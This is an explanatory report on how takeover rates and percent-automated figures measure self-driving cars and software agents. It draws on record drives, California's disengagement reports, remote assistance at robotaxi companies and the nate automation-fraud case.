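# Takeover rates and percent-automated figures as measures of AI agents

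## What takeover metrics are and where they came from

Takeover metrics measure an automated system by how much help it needs from a person. The system may be a self-driving car, a robot, or a software agent (a program that carries out a multi-step computer task, such as fixing a bug, without direction at each step). A person watches the system or stays on call, and occasionally takes control or corrects it. Each such intervention is a takeover. The car industry and its regulators mostly use the term "disengagement", which also covers cases where the automated mode shuts itself off. Its exact definition varies.

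The figures come in two families. A takeover rate is a count divided by an amount of activity:

takeover rate = takeovers ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity during which a takeover could have happened, measured in miles, hours, trips or tasks. Car companies often quote the inverse of the takeover rate, miles per disengagement, so that a larger number means a better result.

A share automated is a fraction, and it is what people usually mean by a phrase like "98 percent autonomous":

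share automated = activity completed without a takeover ÷ total activity

Suppose a car covers 100 miles, and the person at the wheel takes over four times and drives a total of two miles by hand. The share automated is 98 ÷ 100, or 98 percent. The takeover rate is four per 100 miles, or one every 25 miles. Strictly, only the 98 automated miles should count, since nobody can take over a car they are already driving, so the rate is one every 24.5 miles. The difference is trivial as long as the hand-driven part is small.

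The share automated depends on both the takeover rate and how long the person keeps control each time, so a reader given only one of the two figures cannot work out the other. In the example, the person keeps control for half a mile on average, and the share automated is 1 − (0.04 takeovers per mile × 0.5 miles) = 0.98, or 98 percent. Over the same 100 miles, one takeover for a two-mile stretch of roadworks would also give 98 percent, as would forty takeovers of 264 feet each. If each of the original four takeovers were followed by five miles of manual driving, the share automated would drop to 80 percent while the rate stayed at four per 100 miles.

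In a car under test, the person who takes over is usually a safety driver, who sits at the wheel, watches the automated system and steps in when necessary. California DMV (2018), the state's motor vehicle department, included continuous monitoring by a human test driver or remote operator in its definition of an autonomous test vehicle. In remote assistance, someone elsewhere gives a vehicle or agent advice or a confirmation, usually without controlling it directly. The operating conditions, which engineers in the driving industry call the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather, users or types of task on which people run the system.

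### The record drives

As early as 1995, researchers were reporting the percentage of a drive that was automated, when two university groups took experimental cars on very long highway trips a few months apart.

On July 23 of that year, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University left Pittsburgh for San Diego in Navlab 5, a 1990 Pontiac minivan. A video camera below the rearview mirror filmed the road. A program called RALPH (Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler) looked for the center of the lane using whatever cues were available, such as lane markings, road edges, ruts, discolored pavement or the position of the car ahead, and an electric motor turned the steering wheel. Crowe and Jochem (2015), in *Back to the Future*, report that the system steered for 2,797 of 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent. The researchers had to take the wheel in conditions such as newly paved roads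 without lane markings, low sun and shadows, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015). They had made the trip partly to find such places and gather data for improving RALPH. Pomerleau had been fairly confident only of doing better than 90 percent.

The 98.2 percent figure is for steering. Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* states that the researchers handled the throttle and brake. A person therefore controlled the car's speed, and therefore its distance from the traffic ahead, from coast to coast. The people on board also navigated. The car had no digital maps, and its GPS receiver was used to measure speed.

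The German car, VaMP, was a Mercedes sedan belonging to Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Universität der Bundeswehr in Munich. The group had been testing in ordinary public traffic since 1992, when it got permission for an earlier vehicle, a van with military license plates. Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, recalls that the licensing officer had watched the work for six years before agreeing, and that a safety crew was always on board because nobody was allowed to test alone.

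In November 1995 the group drove VaMP from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark, partly in answer to the American trip. The car used black-and-white cameras to control both its steering and its speed for more than 1,600 km (about 1,000 miles). It usually traveled at 80 to 130 km/h and reached 180 km/h on an empty stretch of Autobahn in northern Germany. It went more than 100 km without interruption five times, and about 160 km at the longest. It needed no human support for about 95 percent of what Dickmanns calls "the distance tried."

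Much of the remaining 5 percent seems to have been roadworks. German construction sites have yellow lane markings that override the white ones, and the two look the same in a black-and-white image. The software failed there and would have failed again after an automatic restart, so the safety driver took over until the site ended. On normal stretches, an automatic restart often restored the automated mode without human help. Such failures do not reduce the share of distance driven without human support, though an engineer would certainly want to count them.

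The safety driver also helped in ways that did not count as takeovers and so did not lower the 95 percent figure. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, an account on the website devoted to the group's work, reports more than 400 automatic lane changes, all triggered by the safety driver. This version of the car did not analyze the view to the rear, so the safety driver had to check for faster cars coming from behind. At top speed, the safety driver also had to spot obstacles far ahead.

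*The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* (Dickmanns, 2002) compares the two trips and specifies that the 98 percent refers to steering. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because VaMP automated both steering and speed, while a person worked Navlab 5's pedals. Navlab 5's figure is three points higher, but it would have been zero if only driving with both steering and speed automated had counted. If only steering had counted, VaMP would have scored at least 95 percent, and possibly more, depending on how many of its interruptions involved speed. Even with the same measure, the driving conditions would differ, since Navlab 5 drove on American highways in July and VaMP on the Autobahn in November.

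Twenty years later the auto supplier Delphi sent an Audi with radar, cameras and laser sensors from San Francisco to New York. The car covered nearly 3,400 miles in nine days, and Delphi announced that it had spent 99 percent of the drive in fully automated mode. Carnegie Mellon's article, published that summer for the anniversary of its own trip, called the two crossings "the same feat," but Delphi's car did more of the driving. It controlled its own speed and got through traffic circles and heavy rain. The percentages for the two trips still differed by less than one point.

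Reports differ on what made up the 1 percent of Delphi's trip that a human drove. Durbin's 2015 Associated Press report, *Autonomous car completes 3,400-mile US road trip*, describes two takeovers, one in a construction zone where traffic was weaving about and one when the car would not move into a busy left lane to give room to police stopped on the shoulder. A company spokesperson told NBC Philadelphia that, to save time, a human would take over where police or construction had blocked the road or caused serious congestion. But before the trip, IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Car Aims for First Cross-U.S. Road Trip* had reported that humans would take the wheel whenever the car left the highway. According to a Wired article quoted in Reason's *Robo-Car Drives Across Country 99 Percent Autonomously*, the human drove only when the car left the highway for city streets.

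These accounts are hard to reconcile. One percent of 3,400 miles is 34 miles, or less than four miles a day. Those miles would have to cover the roadworks and every trip onto city streets for a hotel, meal or fuel. That is possible, since many American hotels stand next to a highway ramp, but Delphi may instead have left the city miles out of the total. It is also unclear whether the company was measuring distance, since its announcement gives 99 percent "of the drive" and its technology chief, Jeff Owens, spoke to Durbin of 99 percent "of the time." In a comment reproduced in Stanford CIS's *This Is Big*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, welcomed the trip as long as people also discussed "what was required, what was hard, and what remains to be done." Readers cannot learn those things from a percentage alone.

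### California's disengagement reports

Nobody required these teams to publish a number, so each chose its own. By the time of Delphi's trip, companies testing in California no longer had that choice. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) traces the state's rules to a 2012 law that required the department to regulate autonomous vehicles on public roads. The department's first testing regulations, adopted in 2014, required a driver inside the vehicle.

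Those regulations also required companies to record disengagements and submit a summary every year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations as of 2024, defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the automated mode because the technology has failed or because safe operation requires the test driver to take manual control immediately. Companies must describe the circumstances in language a non-technical person can follow and state who or what initiated the disengagement. They must also report how many miles each vehicle drove in automated mode each month, so anyone can calculate a takeover rate from the number of disengagements and the mileage.

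The first reports covered driving from September 2014 to November 2015, and seven companies had to file them by January 1, 2016. Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times* listed the totals. The last column below is miles divided by disengagements.

| Company | Miles in automated mode | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
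| Google | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Volkswagen | 14,945 | 260 | 57 |
| Delphi | 16,662 | 405 | 41 |
| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| Bosch | 935 | 625 | 1.5 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,337 | 967 | 1.4 |
| Tesla | not stated | 0 | none |

The rule did not require a ranking, but one was easy to compute once the totals were public. Google scores about 900 times better than Mercedes-Benz, though its software was probably not 900 times better. *Autonomous car data released* (ITS International, 2016) reports that Bosch described all of its disengagements as planned technology tests, which would mean that its place near the bottom is a result of its test program. Tesla reported no disengagements and no miles, so it has no rate. The totals themselves are also uncertain. ITS International gives Mercedes-Benz 529 disengagements in 1,379 miles, which would nearly double its score and move it above Bosch.

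The table shows one disengagement every 41 miles for Delphi, which had just crossed the country with 99 percent of the trip automated. At that rate, the 3,400-mile trip would have produced about 83 disengagements, but Durbin's report gives two. The figures may not conflict, partly because the roads were different. ITS International attributes 212 of Delphi's California disengagements to trouble making out road markings or traffic lights, and interstate highways have no traffic lights. The figures also measure different things. The 99 percent is a share automated and the 41 miles is a takeover rate, so many very brief takeovers could give a poor rate while barely lowering the share. A reader in 2016 could have concluded that Delphi's system was nearly finished or barely usable, depending on which figure they used.

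The campaign group Consumer Watchdog immediately used the reports to add up Google's 272 software failures and 69 interventions by test drivers, and asked how the company could propose a car with no steering wheel or brakes. Google emphasized the trend instead. Its figures, reported by eWeek, showed that disengagements in which the driver had to take control immediately fell from one every 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014 to one every 5,318 miles by November 2015. Dixit, Chand and Nair, three transport engineers at UNSW Australia, then used automated miles as their measure of exposure and calculated disengagements per 1,000 miles for each company. They also noted that the companies were not really trying to minimize disengagements at this stage, since the point of testing was to gather as much data as possible while operating safely. This complicates using the rate as a score, as outsiders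 were doing.

California has since repealed the reporting requirement, but people now judge other kinds of automation this way too. Developers of software agents cite how often users interrupt an agent while it is working, or what share of its tasks it finishes alone.

To interpret any of these figures, a reader needs to know what its publisher counted as human help, who decided when to step in, what the publisher divided the count by, and which roads or tasks the test covered. The reader can then ask how much statistical evidence the figure provides and whether a better figure is associated with less harm or better work.

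## What is counted as human help

Anyone who counts takeovers has to decide which events qualify. A car's automated mode can end because the software detects a fault and shuts it off, because the driver dislikes what the car is doing and takes the wheel, or because that day's test plan required the driver to switch it off at a certain point, perhaps to check that the handover works. In a vehicle log, all three may look like the same change from automated to manual driving. But a fault is evidence about the software, a driver's decision is evidence about the software and the driver together, and a scheduled switch-off mainly reflects the test plan.

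### California's definition

Companies filed reports under California's former reporting rule for about a decade. The rule, in the California Code of Regulations, counted a deactivation only if "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or "the safe operation of the vehicle requires" the test driver to take over at once. For a car without a driver, a deactivation counted only if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. The company also had to name who or what initiated the deactivation, which could be the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger.

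California's disengagement rule covered takeovers that either the system or a person started, with a separate condition for each. The condition about failures could be met without any human help, so VaMP's automatic restarts on the Autobahn would have counted as disengagements in California, although they did not lower its 95 percent automated figure.

The definition of a disengagement does not mention planned tests. Read literally, it excludes cases where a driver switches off the automated mode on schedule while the car is driving well. Yet Bosch described all of its first-year disengagements as planned tests, which could mean either scheduled switch-offs or tests meant to provoke failures. Any failures the tests provoked belonged in the count. But if the tests were only scheduled switch-offs, Bosch could have reported no disengagements, and a company near the bottom of the table would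 have had a perfect record.

The rule also depended on what "autonomous mode" meant. Under California DMV's *Definitions*, as they stood in 2024, a car was in autonomous mode when its technology performed the "dynamic driving task." That term covers the real-time work of driving, including steering, accelerating, braking, responding to objects and planning maneuvers, but not choosing the destination or any intermediate stops. Neither of the 1995 cars was ever in autonomous mode by this standard, because a person worked Navlab 5's pedals and VaMP's safety driver decided when to change lanes.

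For cars without a driver, the more important consequence was that help from a distance could go unreported. A disengagement required autonomous mode to be deactivated. If someone in an office told a stopped car that it could go around a delivery van, and the car's own software then steered around it, autonomous mode stayed on and there was nothing to report. Even remote driving fitted the old definitions badly. The department defined "conventional mode," the alternative to autonomous mode, as control by a person in the driver's seat, so a car steered from an office would have been in neither mode.

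### Any deactivation, or only some?

The California DMV and Waymo, the largest company it regulates, have described the old rule in incompatible ways. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the regulations that replaced the rule in 2026, says the rule required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions." *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) uses "disengagement" for any event in which the automated mode ends, but notes in a footnote that the term in California's regulations covers only "certain safety-relevant disengagements."

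The wording supports Waymo's reading. If every deactivation counted, the conditions about failure and safe operation would have no purpose. The department may still be right about what companies reported. Whether safe operation "requires" a takeover is a judgment call, and a cautious company might report doubtful cases to stay on good terms with the agency that issues its permit. According to the same document, stakeholders wanted a new measure to avoid "overreporting" of routine deactivations. That word would be odd if the rule required those reports, so some companies may have been filing more than it required. If so, the published rates were never on the same scale, because each company had applied its own reading of the rule.

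The choice of reading probably makes a very large difference to the count. Schwall and colleagues write that only "a tiny fraction" of Waymo's disengagements are related to safety. In their hypothetical example, the car begins to slow for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The operator can tell that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, so takes over and resumes the original speed. Waymo would count that as a disengagement. It would not be one under California's text, because the car had not failed and would only have been slow.

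After a disengagement, Waymo simulates what the car would have done if the operator had left it alone. The simulated car touches something in less than 0.1 percent of cases. The paper lists 29 such contacts from 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. That implies more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. Google's figure in California's first reports was one every 1,244 miles. Compared directly, these figures would suggest that the software became six times worse in four years. The roads and cars were different, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the two sources defined disengagements differently.

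California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out a new measure, the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure," which is a malfunction that keeps the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The company has to report it only when the test driver takes over in response. The new measure excludes the pedestrian case and the scheduled switch-off, but it is unclear whether it includes a takeover when every component is working as designed and the car is about to turn left in front of a truck. That takeover clearly counted under the old rule, because safe operation required it, but now it counts only if a bad decision is a malfunction. The definition also covers situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited," but a company could argue that a system that has always made this mistake is not degraded.

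The table compares the definitions. Some of the entries are inferences from general wording, particularly those for planned tests.

| Event | California's old rule as written | Old rule as California DMV described it in 2026 | Schwall and colleagues | California's new measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fails, then restarts without help | Counted | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Software fails and the driver takes over | Counted | Counted | Counted | Counted |
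| Driver takes over to prevent a crash | Counted | Counted | Counted | Only after a malfunction |
| Driver takes over for a routine reason | Not counted | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Driver switches off for a planned test | Not counted | Counted | Counted | Not counted |
| Remote worker gives advice while the automated mode stays on | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

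### Remote assistance at Cruise and Waymo

The last row describes the usual form of help for a robotaxi, which has nobody at the wheel. The public learned how common this help could be in November 2023, when the New York Times reported that workers at Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, intervened to help its cars every 2.5 to five miles. The report followed an October 2 crash in San Francisco, in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California had since suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise had grounded its driverless fleet.

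According to CNBC's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, responded on the web forum Hacker News that the company's cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time on average in complex urban environments. A spokesperson said a session occurred every four to five miles. Vogt objected to counting each session as an intervention because a car often opened one before it was certain to need help, and in many of those cases it resolved the problem before a person looked at it. He said many other sessions were requests to confirm that the car could proceed, which took seconds, while some took longer because a person had to guide the car through a tricky situation. The spokesperson added that the advisers gave the car information about where to go but did not control it.

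In Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, the distinction between opening a remote session and needing one had already disappeared. The cars opened a session every 4 to 5 miles, but Cruise did not publish how often they required one. The "many" sessions that needed nobody could have been a fifth of the total or four fifths, so a reader could not subtract them.

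Cruise's figures are at least consistent with each other. If its cars averaged 15 miles per hour in city traffic, which is a reasonable assumption, they covered four to five miles in 16 to 20 minutes. Two to four percent of that time is roughly 20 to 50 seconds, a plausible average for a mix of quick confirmations and a few long sessions. The spokesperson also said there was about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars during driverless operations. With each car in a session 2 to 4 percent of the time, an assistant would have been busy for 30 to 80 percent of a shift, or less if some sessions closed before anyone looked at them.

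It would still be strange to describe this as "96 to 98 percent" automated. The software was also steering during the sessions, so the share was close to 100 percent by the usual standard of who controls the car. The share was lower if any human involvement counts as help, though how much lower depends on the sessions nobody answered. Both measures are defensible, and the company would naturally prefer the higher one.

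Vogt also wrote that the rate was already low enough that reducing it further would have no large cost benefit, and that having people review certain situations was useful. Cruise could have lowered its session count at any time by setting the software to wait longer before requesting help. This would not have made the cars more capable, and they might have blocked more intersections while they waited. The session count therefore partly measures a setting the company chooses. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to the federal vehicle safety agency, told CNBC that people on call are standard in the industry. She was more concerned about how companies use them, and wanted to know whether the car in the October collision had contacted a person and what that person did. Cruise declined to say.

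Waymo has published how many remote assistance agents it has on duty, but not how many sessions they handle. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of February 17, 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week, the vehicles drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides.

Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent is two to three times Cruise's, but this overstates the difference because Waymo counted its whole fleet, including cars that are charging or parked, while Cruise counted only cars on the road. At the same assumed 15 miles per hour, four million miles a week means that about 1,600 Waymo cars are moving at an average moment, or 23 per agent, which is only a small advantage over Cruise. Waymo's 70 agents also include a team that deals with the aftermath of collisions and coordinates with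 emergency responders, so not all of them are available for routine requests.

The staffing figures limit how much help people could be giving. Seventy human agents on duty around the clock supply about 42 million seconds of work a week, or ten and a half seconds for each mile the fleet drives. If each session lasted 30 seconds and the agents worked without a break, they could handle about one session every three miles. The true frequency could be anywhere below that, and the published numbers don't narrow it further. Large-scale remote driving is ruled out, however, because 70 people can't steer 1,600 moving cars.

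### Why the companies withhold the frequency

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about remote assistance. He asked how often they use it, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of sessions lead to human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan. That proportion would separate the sessions in which a person made a difference from those the car resolved alone, a distinction Cruise's figures had left unclear.

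*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies declined to disclose how often remote operators help their vehicles. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Elsewhere in the letter, Aurora describes operational details as sensitive and proprietary. Nuro cited security, privacy, and proprietary information. Tesla skipped the question, going from part (b) to part (d), and closed by saying that answers to some of the inquiries would reveal trade secrets. Zoox described how its system works but gave neither a frequency nor a specific reason for omitting it.

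Motional reports in its letter that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual static obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6 percent. Motional presents the drop as progress, and it probably is. But the share could have fallen because obstacle cases became much rarer per mile or because other requests became much more common. Motional doesn't give the frequency of these interactions, which a reader would need to tell which happened.

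May Mobility made the most substantial objection. It argued that its rate changes continually as the technology develops and that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so the figures would not be comparable and could mislead people. California's disengagement reports support this, since outsiders turned them into a ranking. But the argument better supports adopting a common definition than publishing nothing. May Mobility also classed the answer as confidential business information.

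Waymo's letter gives two reasons for withholding data on its cars' requests for help, and they are hard to reconcile. It says the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance" of the driving system, since the car resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. It also calls the requested data a trade secret that would give competitors "deep insights into Waymo's internal engineering progress." If competitors could learn that much from the data, a regulator should be able to learn something from it too. Waymo's best defense is that only the detailed breakdown is informative, not the raw count. But Markey had requested part of that breakdown when he asked what proportion of sessions change the driving plan.

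Some of what Waymo describes would make a raw count of requests to its human agents misleading. The agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean or occupied to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and a total that weights these equally would be a poor measure of driving ability. A company could deal with this by publishing the driving requests separately. The software may also contact an agent as a precaution when it could confidently proceed without one, and it can reject the advice it gets.

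Senator Edward J. Markey argues that companies should disclose how often their cars depend on people, because the public can't otherwise judge their bold claims about autonomy and safety. His office says that if remote workers help frequently, the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention" even when nobody is driving them remotely. But frequent remote sessions wouldn't show heavy reliance if most of them end before a person contributes anything. Only the companies know whether most do, and they have asked everyone else to trust them on this.

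Senator Markey's report scrutinizes Tesla most closely. Most of the companies told Markey that their remote workers cannot drive the cars, but Tesla's can if other options have failed. According to Tesla's letter, a worker can take direct control only when the car is stationary or nearly so, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a remote worker prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never used it outside training. These cases are much closer to an ordinary takeover than advice is. California's new regulations separately define a "remote assistant," who supplies information or revised goals, and a "remote driver," who performs some or all of the driving in real time. A company that adopted those terms could publish separate counts for remote assistance and remote driving.

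However, advice can matter as much as control. Each company assured Senator Markey that its software would disregard dangerous guidance, but his report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Because the car stayed in automated mode throughout, a record of takeovers would show neither the worker's intervention nor the violation it contributed to.

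California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that wants to run cars without a driver to tell regulators what triggers remote assistance, how quickly people respond, how they are trained, and the average and maximum delay in the connection. The list doesn't include how often remote sessions occur, though it is not exhaustive.

### The nate case

Robotaxi companies acknowledge that they use human helpers, but prosecutors allege that the founder of nate, a shopping app started in New York in 2018, hid the app's helpers. The app offered to complete a purchase on any retail website with a single tap. When a user pressed "buy" on a pair of sneakers, for example, artificial intelligence would supposedly choose the size, enter the billing and shipping details, and confirm the order.

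The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced criminal charges against the founder, Albert Saniger, in April 2025 (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The indictment alleges that Saniger told investors the app was fully automated except for certain "edge cases," when its automation rate was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center were completing the purchases by hand. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, sued on the same day. Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

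The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces an exchange that shows how an automation figure can mislead. An employee of a venture capital fund asked about the app's failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved," which this report calls the takeover rate. On or about February 28, 2020, Saniger replied with a success rate of 93 to 97 percent, or above 99 percent for the company's target audiences and the sites they used most. The fund invested $4 million five weeks later. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all of the orders at the time.

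More honest companies use qualifications similar to those in Saniger's answer. His answer covered "the automation piece only," leaving out failures such as a declined credit card or an item out of stock. The lower range also assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world," which nate did not have. The figure measured successful orders, which could include those where a contractor in the Philippines bought the right sneakers.

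The investor could not have discovered this by trying the app, either. The same employee had used it to make a purchase, and the purchase went through. Testing the output can show that a system works, but not whether software or a person is doing the work. To a customer, an order that a person typed in looks the same as one that software completed, except perhaps for the delay. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those orders promptly.

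The company had the correct figure. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, nate kept an "automation rate dashboard," and Saniger restricted access to it, telling employees among other things that the data was a trade secret. In June 2021, when the company closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee messaged Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero." The robotaxi companies have also invoked trade secrets, but the similarity is limited because Waymo's staffing figures are incompatible with people secretly doing the driving. An equivalent figure for nate, orders per contractor per hour, would have immediately shown that contractors were processing the orders.

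From the fall of 2021, nate did automate a significant portion of its orders, using what the SEC calls "bots," programs that worked only on websites the company had specifically trained them for. Saniger had earlier told investors that such bots crash whenever a merchant changes its site. The percentage of orders automated would have correctly risen from zero once software was completing purchases. It would still have misled an investor who was paying for a system that could understand any website, because it measures only how much of the work was done without people, not what kind of software did it.

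A news report in June 2022 cast doubt on nate's use of AI. The company could not complete its next funding round and shut down in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars. *The First Real Test* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the prosecution as the first case over statements about AI to head toward trial instead of a settlement. As of June 11, 2026, Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for November 5. The SEC's civil suit had moved more slowly because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain. The first conference in that suit was due on June 26.

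## How the supervising person changes the figure

Two companies could define a takeover the same way, test identical cars on the same road and still publish different rates, because their drivers step in at different moments. Dixit and colleagues report that the companies testing in California told their drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary, whether for comfort, for safety or because another road user was behaving erratically. When the car ahead brakes, one driver takes over at once and another waits to see whether the software will react. If it does, only the first driver has added a takeover to the record.

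### A model of takeovers and missed hazards

A small model shows how this affects the published figure. Let h be the rate of hazards, meaning situations in which the system is about to do something dangerous or unlawful and a person needs to step in. Let d be the share of those hazards that the supervising person catches. Let f be the rate of unnecessary takeovers, after which the system would have continued safely and lawfully. Then

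recorded takeovers = hd + f

missed hazards = h(1 − d)

Suppose two cars run the same software, which produces ten hazards per 10,000 miles. A cautious driver catches 95 percent of them and also takes over ten times unnecessarily, for 9.5 + 10 = 19.5 recorded takeovers and 0.5 missed hazards. A relaxed driver catches 80 percent and takes over unnecessarily twice, for 8 + 2 = 10 recorded takeovers and 2 missed hazards. The company with the relaxed driver can advertise 1,000 miles per takeover instead of 513, even though its driver misses four times as many hazards.

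A count of takeovers leaves out the hazards that the supervising person misses, although the danger in a supervised test comes largely from these. Most missed hazards don't end in a crash, because another driver brakes or the road happens to be empty.

Adding the two equations together and rearranging gives

recorded takeovers = h + f − missed hazards

Each hazard the driver misses lowers the takeover count by one. So does each hazard that engineers eliminate by fixing the software, if the driver would have caught it. Nobody can tell from the total which happened. Ten takeovers per 10,000 miles could come from the relaxed driver above, who misses two hazards; from software with five hazards and a driver who catches them all and takes over needlessly five times; or from software with twenty hazards and a driver who misses ten and never takes over needlessly.

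Better software can make a test more dangerous if it leads the driver to pay less attention. Suppose the engineers halve the hazards to five per 10,000 miles, and the cautious driver is so impressed that they become as inattentive as the relaxed one. Recorded takeovers fall from 19.5 to 6, which looks like progress, but missed hazards double from 0.5 to 1. The engineers would have to cut hazards to a quarter of the original number just to offset the driver's loss of attention.

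The model simplifies by giving equal weight to a car that rolls through an empty junction and one that heads for a cyclist. It also treats d and f as independent, though in practice they tend to rise together, because a careful driver who acts on slighter suspicions catches more hazards but also makes more unnecessary takeovers.

Real tests can have far more takeovers of little consequence than the ten in the example. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* reported that Uber tracked three rates for its test cars in early 2017: miles between all interventions, miles between "critical" ones that avoided harm or damage, and miles between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* reported that in one week of March, drivers intervened about every 0.67 miles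 on one Arizona route and every 1.3 miles on another. Takeovers to prevent a serious accident came only once every 200 miles, according to Fortune (2017). That is very roughly 200 takeovers of all kinds for each critical one. Some of the others must have corrected clumsy or unlawful driving, but Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor, told BuzzFeed News that the drivers seemed to be intervening regularly out of caution.

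### The incentive to step in late

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, thinks that publishing takeover rates encourages companies to supervise less carefully. In a post on his blog, Safe Autonomy, he argues that a company looks worse on the metric if it tells its safety drivers to be extra quick to take over. If the press ranks companies by the metric, and perhaps the next round of funding depends on it, there is pressure not to take over in borderline cases. This can happen without anyone intending harm, because people can persuade themselves that the car is probably safe enough.

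In Koopman's hypothetical example, a test car is about to run a red light late at night. The driver, who has been told to keep the numbers looking good, sees no cross traffic and lets it happen. Deliberately ignoring a hazard reduces d and improves the published rate, just as missing one through drowsiness does.

In an outwardly similar case in December 2016, people saw Uber's cars running red lights in San Francisco with safety drivers aboard. Morris (2018) reports in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* that the company first blamed one of the drivers, but the fault later turned out to be in the automated system. A car that runs a red light without a takeover adds nothing to the takeover count. But there is no evidence that the drivers held back to keep the count low, and they may have reacted too late. Koopman doesn't accuse any company of avoiding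 takeovers for that reason either. His argument is about what the metric rewards, and it would fail if companies feared a crash much more than they valued a good ranking. Many probably do, but that fear is weakest in the borderline cases Koopman has in mind, where a crash seems unlikely.

Koopman also notes that a company's takeovers could rise after it improved its drivers' training, so safer testing would make the car look worse. He recommends that governments stop requiring these reports and ask for measures of how safely companies test. Brad Templeton, a consultant who once advised Uber's self-driving group, reached the same view in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019). In a comment below the post, he suggested making a robot's crash cost its owner two or three times what a negligent human driver would pay. This would penalize the company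 for harm and leave its drivers free to take over whenever they want. Neither Koopman nor Templeton claims that good measures of testing safety are easy to devise.

California eventually dropped the old reports. But its new measure counts a malfunction only when the test driver takes over in response, so malfunctions the driver misses still improve the figure.

### Judging takeovers after the fact

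Companies have long tried to correct for cautious drivers by deciding afterward which takeovers mattered. In its report to California for 2016, Waymo explained that its cars switched in and out of automated mode "many thousands" of times a year, mostly for routine reasons, and that it reported only the 124 cases related to safety. Waymo quoted the state's reason for adopting its definition of a disengagement, which was to ensure that companies were "not reporting each common or routine disengagement." That supports Waymo's reading of the old rule over California's 2026 reading.

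If the reviewers are perfect, after-the-fact review removes f from the count. The table applies this review to the two drivers in the example and to a third driver who is asleep. All figures are for 10,000 miles with ten hazards.

| Driver | Recorded takeovers | After removing unnecessary takeovers | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 19.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Relaxed | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Asleep | 0 | 0 | 10 |

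Review brings the figures for the cautious and relaxed drivers much closer together, but the relaxed driver's figure still looks better and the sleeping driver's looks perfect, because even a perfect review leaves hd, which falls when d falls.

Reviewers also have to decide what would have been dangerous. In Koopman's second hypothetical example, a company counts a takeover only if a simulation shows that the car would have hit something. A driver takes over because the car is passing close to a pedestrian. Leaving the takeover out is reasonable if the simulated car clears the pedestrian by 10 to 20 feet, but the company's rule also leaves it out if the car clears them by one inch, when it ought to count.

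Google's first report shows how much the takeover count depends on the threshold for reporting. Its engineers simulated what would have happened without the 69 takeovers that its drivers initiated, and found that 13 would have ended in a collision. Dixit and colleagues report that the other 56 were still safety-critical, for reasons such as traffic lights, traffic law, or yielding to pedestrians and cyclists. Google reported all 69, but a company that counted only predicted collisions would have reported 13 for the same driving, about four fifths fewer.

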